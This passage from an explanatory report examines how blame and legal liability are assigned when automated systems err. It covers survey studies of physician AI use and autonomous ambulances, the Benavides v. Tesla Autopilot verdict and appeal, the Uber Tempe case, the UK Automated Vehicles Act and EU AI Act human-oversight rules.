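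Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision to accept or reject an AI's treatment advice had harmed a patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. If doctors know this, they may follow advice they believe is wrong, and the risk of liability would then encourage automation bias.

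However, doctors cannot avoid blame by leaving everything to the machine. Arnestad's participants also blamed humans who could have overridden an AI system but let it read X-rays by itself. Some workers at the Israeli dairy were similarly inconsistent.

### Ambulance crews judging their own job

Most of these participants had never done the job they were judging. For *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) instead surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan. They asked the staff to imagine an ambulance that drove itself without anyone on board needing to touch the wheel or pedals, and to say who would be most responsible if it crashed.

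| Most responsible party | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 (61.8%) | 19 (55.9%) |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 (23.5%) | 9 (26.5%) |
| Fire department | 5 (14.7%) | 6 (17.6%) |

The staff trusted the ambulance less and felt more anxious about it in emergencies, but 30 of the 34 named the same party as responsible for both emergency and non-emergency driving. Eighteen of those 30 named the crew and gave it about 85 percent of the responsibility on average, even though crew members had the same job as they did and might be treating a patient when the ambulance crashed. This suggests that people sometimes assign responsibility by professional role even when the role no longer includes control.

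The survey is too small to show what ambulance crews in general think. All 34 staff came from one station, and even with a random sample of that size, the true figure behind the 61.8 percent could plausibly lie between 45 and 76 percent. Only one of the staff had used a highly automated driving service.

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi's questions were also vague. They did not describe the crash or say whether the crew could have intervened, and they asked about "operational responsibility" without defining it. Some staff may have meant that the crew would have to deal with the consequences, not that it would deserve blame. One participant would refuse to switch the automation on if drivers might have to answer for its crashes.

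### From a story to a real accident

Vignette experiments are good at showing which facts affect people's judgements. An experimenter can write two accounts of a fatal crash that differ only in whether the vehicle had a manual mode, which would be impossible to arrange with real crashes, and randomly assign readers to one of them.

The actual level of blame is much harder to predict. A story can state that the second driver should have swerved, but after a real crash people may argue for years about what the driver could have seen. News reports also contain upsetting details and photographs, and people discuss them with others who already have an opinion. Awad and colleagues acknowledge these differences but argue that answers to hypothetical questions are more reliable when people judge someone else's behaviour than when they predict their own, which gives some reason to trust experiments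 on blame.

Public opinion may also have changed. Awad and colleagues collected their data between 2016 and 2019, when few people had used partial driving automation. Even in Beckers's later study, 201 of the 250 people recruited had rarely or never driven with it. People who have repeatedly had to correct such a car's mistakes might judge both the car and its driver differently.

Mock jurors read only a short summary, and nobody loses a career or money because of their verdict. Real jurors hear evidence from both sides and have to discuss it. Franklin and colleagues expect social influence to magnify small differences in blame, because people tend to adopt the majority's view. But discussion could also reduce a bias, for example if a juror pointed out how hard it is to watch a reliable machine for hours.

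Real juries may also have to divide fault into percentages, as one did in a case against Tesla. Joo's results suggest that dividing fault this way could make a company's share look smaller than if jurors rated each party separately. In some countries, court-appointed experts decide whether a doctor is liable, so a survey of the public there would be a better guide to the doctor's reputation than to the likely verdict.

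## Court decisions and legal rules on responsibility

When a court assigns responsibility, someone may have to pay damages or serve a sentence. Courts also answer narrower questions than volunteers in blame experiments do. A civil jury may decide whether a defect in a car contributed to an injury, and a criminal court may decide whether one person committed a particular offence. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the first federal jury in the United States to reach a verdict on a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a partial driving automation system, found both the driver and the carmaker at fault.

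### The Key Largo crash

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot would not exceed 45 mph by itself on that kind of road, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62 mph while the car kept steering. He dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it.

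The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee acknowledged that the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, so at his speed he had about 11 seconds to see it.

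The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked. About 66 seconds before the impact, the dashboard had shown McGee a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and gave only a visual alert. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the automatic emergency braking.

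### What each side argued

Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was the only cause of the crash. He had admitted that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, especially with the driver's foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that people also reach for phones in ordinary cars, and that nobody could know whether McGee would have done so without Autopilot.

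The plaintiffs, Angulo and the estate of Benavides, accepted that McGee had been careless but argued that Tesla's design made such carelessness more likely and did too little to prevent it. The owner's manual said Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on anywhere, including on Card Sound Road. General Motors already restricted its system to suitable roads. The plaintiffs also said that Tesla monitored drivers poorly, that the car should have reacted to what it had detected, and that the name "Autopilot" and the company's publicity encouraged people to trust the system too much.

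In the three months that McGee had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often cleared the lockout by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive, then carried on using Autopilot. He had already been locked out once on his final trip. This evidence counts against both McGee and Tesla. McGee had been warned repeatedly that he was not supervising the car properly, and Tesla had recorded every lockout but relied on a penalty that a driver could cancel at the roadside.

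Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims about manufacturing and misrepresentation but sent those about design and warnings to the jury. She explained that under Florida law, a defect can be a legal cause of an injury without being its only or main cause. Because she had to view the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour at that stage, she decided only that a jury could reasonably accept their argument about automation complacency, not whether it was correct.

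The evidence of complacency was mixed. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, testified that McGee had become complacent and confused about what Autopilot could do, but she had no study showing that its name confused drivers. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. His testimony is more direct evidence, but he had a reason to share the blame when he gave it. He was also controlling the speed himself, so the crash is a less clear example of overreliance than the San Antonio BlueCruise crash, in which the system controlled both speed and steering.

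### A third of the fault and $243 million

In August 2025, after deliberating for seven hours according to the Miami Herald, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Juries do not give reasons, so we don't know which of the plaintiffs' complaints persuaded this one. The split roughly follows what each party controlled. McGee controlled his speed and where he looked, while Tesla controlled where Autopilot would work and what happened to drivers who ignored its warnings.

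Tesla has to pay far more than a third of the damages because the jury awarded punitive as well as compensatory damages. Compensatory damages make up for the victims' losses, and each party owes only its share of them. Punitive damages punish a defendant and deter others from doing the same. The jury imposed them on Tesla alone, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them. The law firm Hanson Bridgett gives the jury's full compensatory figures, which readers can use to calculate Tesla's share of those damages.

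| | Jury's full award | What Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.47 million (33%) |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million (33%) |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

Punitive damages are about 82 percent of what Tesla was ordered to pay. McGee's 67 percent share of the compensation is $86.43 million, but this judgment does not require him to pay it. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that he had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

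Tesla faced heavy punitive damages despite having the smaller share of the fault because such damages depend on how bad its own conduct was, not on how its fault compared with McGee's. In Florida cases about car design, the manufacturer must have shown a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because the NTSB had recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. There was evidence that Tesla could have done this and had not.

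A Florida appeals court had taken a different view in February 2025 in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case. It refused to let the plaintiff seek punitive damages, partly because it considered Autopilot state of the art and compliant with industry standards. Bloom replied that the *Banner* court had ruled at an earlier stage of the case, with much less evidence of what Tesla knew and could have changed.

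### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that the plaintiffs' lawyers had prejudiced the jury with evidence about Elon Musk's statements, other crashes and Tesla's handling of the data from McGee's car. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

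The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, supports Tesla. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict will discourage carmakers from offering safety features, since Tesla might have avoided liability by selling a car with no driver assistance. This is a serious concern if such features save lives overall. But the plaintiffs did not argue that Tesla should have left Autopilot out. A carmaker can offer such a system and still prevent drivers from using it on unsuitable roads, as General Motors did.

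The appeal also concerns the size of the punitive damages, which Florida generally limits to three times the compensatory damages. Bloom based the limit on the full $129 million in compensation, which allows up to $387 million. The Chamber says the limit should be based on Tesla's share of the compensation, $42.57 million, which allows only $127.71 million. If the appeals court agrees, Tesla's total bill will fall to about $170 million.

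The Chamber also argues that, in a case like this, the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $85 million. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla could have settled for less than that, $60 million, before the trial.

### The Uber operator's guilty plea

In the Tempe crash, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking at her phone. Only the operator was held criminally responsible. In March 2019, the Arizona county prosecutor reviewing the case found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

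The operator had less control over her work than McGee had over his driving. He owned his car and chose when to use Autopilot, whereas Uber had designed her job and removed other safeguards. If courts assigned responsibility only by control, Uber would probably bear more of it in Tempe than Tesla would in Key Largo.

Much of the contrast comes from the difference between civil and criminal cases. The Florida jury had to decide whether a defect in the car was a substantial cause of the harm, and it could divide the fault by percentage. A criminal court has to decide whether the prosecution has proved beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant committed a crime, and it does not divide the fault. A company can therefore make a crash much more likely without committing an offence that prosecutors can prove.

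No court cleared Uber. A prosecutor decided not to charge the company, and because the operator pleaded guilty, no jury heard her defence. Uber had settled with members of the pedestrian's family soon after the crash, so no civil jury compared the company's fault with the operator's either. The lesser charge may reflect doubts about how responsible she was for the death, but both sides in a plea bargain also want to avoid the risk of a trial.

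The only person convicted was the operator, who had the least power over the system. This fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The conviction is defensible because the operator was using a phone, but it does not fully explain the crash.

### Britain's user-in-charge

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to define the driver's legal responsibility in advance. Under the Act, the British government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and has immunity from many driving offences, such as dangerous driving and speeding.

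A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes over responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it should disclose. The user-in-charge keeps some duties, such as being fit to drive and having insurance. If the vehicle signals that the user must take over, the user's immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out.

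This design matches responsibility to control well while the system is driving. Under it, people do not have to watch a reliable machine for hours, a task Bainbridge thought they were bad at, and then take the blame for failing.

The handover is more troubling because a user who has lawfully stopped watching the road may regain legal responsibility before understanding what is happening. Some drivers in the takeover experiments needed far longer than average just to resume control. Under the Act, an authorised vehicle must give the user enough time to prepare and must deal safely with a user who never responds. This is a good rule if regulators set the time by how long slow or distracted people need to understand the situation, rather than by how quickly an average driver can take the wheel.

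The Act would not have protected someone like McGee. Autopilot and BlueCruise require a driver to monitor the road, so cars with these systems do not qualify as self-driving, and their drivers keep the usual responsibility. The Act addresses part of this problem by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so the immunity has yet to be tested.

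### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This is almost the opposite of releasing people from the duty to supervise. The systems that the Act classes as high-risk include programs that help select job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Article 14 does not apply directly to ordinary cars, which have their own EU approval rules.

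Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

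Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU then passed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

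As written, the AI Act assigns responsibility sensibly. It gives duties to developers, who control the design, and to employers, who control training and workload, rather than just naming a person to watch the machine. This resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires someone who understands a system and accepts responsibility for its effects.

Experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that making people aware of the bias will achieve much. Teaching Skitka's students about it helped them reject wrong advice, but not notice problems the computer had not flagged. A company could satisfy the wording of the rule by providing a training course and a stop button, then blame an employee who did not stop the system.

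A defender can reply that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and awareness of bias is only one part of it. A regulator could ask a developer to show that people using the system catch its mistakes, for example by testing them on cases with known errors. This would be a much better safeguard than a warning about bias, but the article does not specify such a test or how many mistakes people must catch. The article's value will depend on the technical standards and on how strictly regulators enforce them.

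With some exceptions, the article also requires at least two people to separately verify certain identifications by remote biometric systems, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on them. Skitka's pairs did no better than students working alone, but they shared one job, so two independent checks might catch more errors.

Article 14 also leaves open who pays when oversight fails. That depends mainly on other laws, including national liability rules. An employer that breaks its duties under the AI Act could still try to hold an employee responsible in a separate dispute.

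### Few verdicts and many settlements

The Miami Herald reports that *Benavides* was the first of three cases over three years in which jurors found Tesla at fault, so it should not be treated as the typical result of a lawsuit about automation. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the jury cleared the company. The driver in that crash had been drinking.

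The compensation a carmaker owes can depend as much on who sues as on what the company did. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so nobody could say they had misused the car. In most US states, according to Marquette University Law School, an injured driver whom a jury found 67 percent responsible would receive nothing from the carmaker. The same finding about Tesla's design could therefore require the company to pay over $40 million in compensation to bystanders but nothing to the driver.

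Most cases end without a finding on responsibility. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes a settlement over a woman killed in Arizona in 2023 while directing traffic around an earlier crash. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports another, over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California with Autopilot on, killing the driver. The judge in that case had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraud claim to go ahead. The terms of both settlements are secret.

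Carmakers have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the few cases that reach a verdict may make them look less responsible than they are. But carmakers may also settle weak claims to avoid legal costs and bad publicity, so a settlement is not an admission of fault.

The results also do not transfer easily between countries. In the Chinese case described earlier, a court convicted the driver of a Level 2 car even though the system could not recognise stationary obstacles. A driver in Britain or Florida could also face prosecution for failing to watch the road. But many European legal systems do not allow punitive damages, so a court there might order Tesla to pay only compensation, even if it agreed with every finding of the Florida jury.
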